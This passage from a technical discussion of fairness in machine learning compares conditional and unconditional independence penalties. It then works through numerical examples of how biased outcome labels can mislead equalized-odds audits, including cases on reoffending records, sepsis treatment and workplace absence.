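| HSIC | 0.744 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.868 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.757 | 0.854 | 0.807 | 0.867 |

Without a penalty, accuracy was 0.819 for shape and 0.791 for colour. The three conditional penalties differed by at most 1.4 points, while conditioning raised accuracy by 4 to 28 points. On photographs of cats and dogs, where the training sets linked species to fur colour to varying degrees, conditional HSIC beat plain HSIC in all ten biased mixtures, by up to 4.2 points.

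Reimers and colleagues also prove that, for linear relationships, when S correlates with the label in the training data, the best classifier satisfies conditional independence but not unconditional independence. This is the objection to demographic parity that Hardt and colleagues restated.

In the same data, conditioning on Y can miss a model's reliance on S. A network that sorted the training images perfectly by colour alone would also satisfy equalized odds on them, because its output would be constant within each class. When S nearly determines Y, the training data provide almost no evidence about which of the two the model relies on. In the photographs, where species and fur colour were perfectly linked, conditional HSIC gained no more than 1 point over plain HSIC.

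### Biased labels

Equalized odds conditions on the recorded Y, which in many applications differs from the true outcome. Data on reoffending, for example, usually record rearrests, which also depend on whom the police arrest. If such a record is biased, conditioning on it can hide unfairness.

Suppose groups a and b each have 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people. The records mark all the qualified people in group a as Y = 1, but only 70 of those in group b. A predictor that copies the records scores zero on every measure within each label class, whatever the kernel or estimator. But it selects 100% of the truly qualified people in group a and 70% in group b, which gives an HGR of 0.42 among them.

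A predictor that classifies everyone correctly also scores badly against these records. Group b has 130 people recorded as Y = 0, of whom 30 are in fact qualified. The predictor selects those 30, a rate of 23%, and selects no one recorded as Y = 0 in group a. Its HGR in the class Y = 0 is 0.34, so an audit would rate the biased predictor as fair and the correct one as unfair.

Reporting the unconditional measures as well would show that the copying predictor selects 50% of group a and 35% of group b, which would prompt questions. This difference points to a problem here because the groups are equally qualified. If group b really had 70 qualified people, a perfect predictor with error-free records would produce the same numbers, so only outside knowledge can distinguish the two cases.

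Another reply is to find a label that the suspected bias doesn't affect. Liu and colleagues did something like this with intensive-care data. Their network learned from clinicians' decisions when to treat sepsis, but the ground truth for outcomes came from organ-failure scores and lactate levels measured a few hours later. With the FairCOCCO penalty, the equal opportunity gap between men and women fell from 0.05 to 0.00, and accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.81.

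An accurate label can still raise the objection. Reimers and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts absence from work. Pregnancy may make women's recorded absences longer, and an employer may want the predictions to ignore that effect. The paper's proof in favour of conditioning assumes that S does not influence the label, which excludes this case. Equalized odds would let the system predict longer absences for women to the extent that their recorded absences are longer. Someone who objects to that could use demographic parity or remove pregnancy leave from the label.

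If no better label exists, the auditor can calculate how much label error would change the result. In the running example, suppose that 20 of the 100 people in group b with Y = 0 were actually positive. The predictor selected 30 of those 100, so it selected between 0 and 20 of the mislabelled people. Group b's true positive rate is then between 60/120 = 0.5 and 80/120 = 0.67, and the gap to group a's 0.8 is between 0.13 and 0.3, compared with the recorded 0.2. Group b's false positive rate is between 0.125 and 0.375, so its gap to group a's 0.1 could be as small as 0.025. Label errors of this size in group b could not remove the gap in true positive rates, but they could account for nearly all of the gap in false positive rates.
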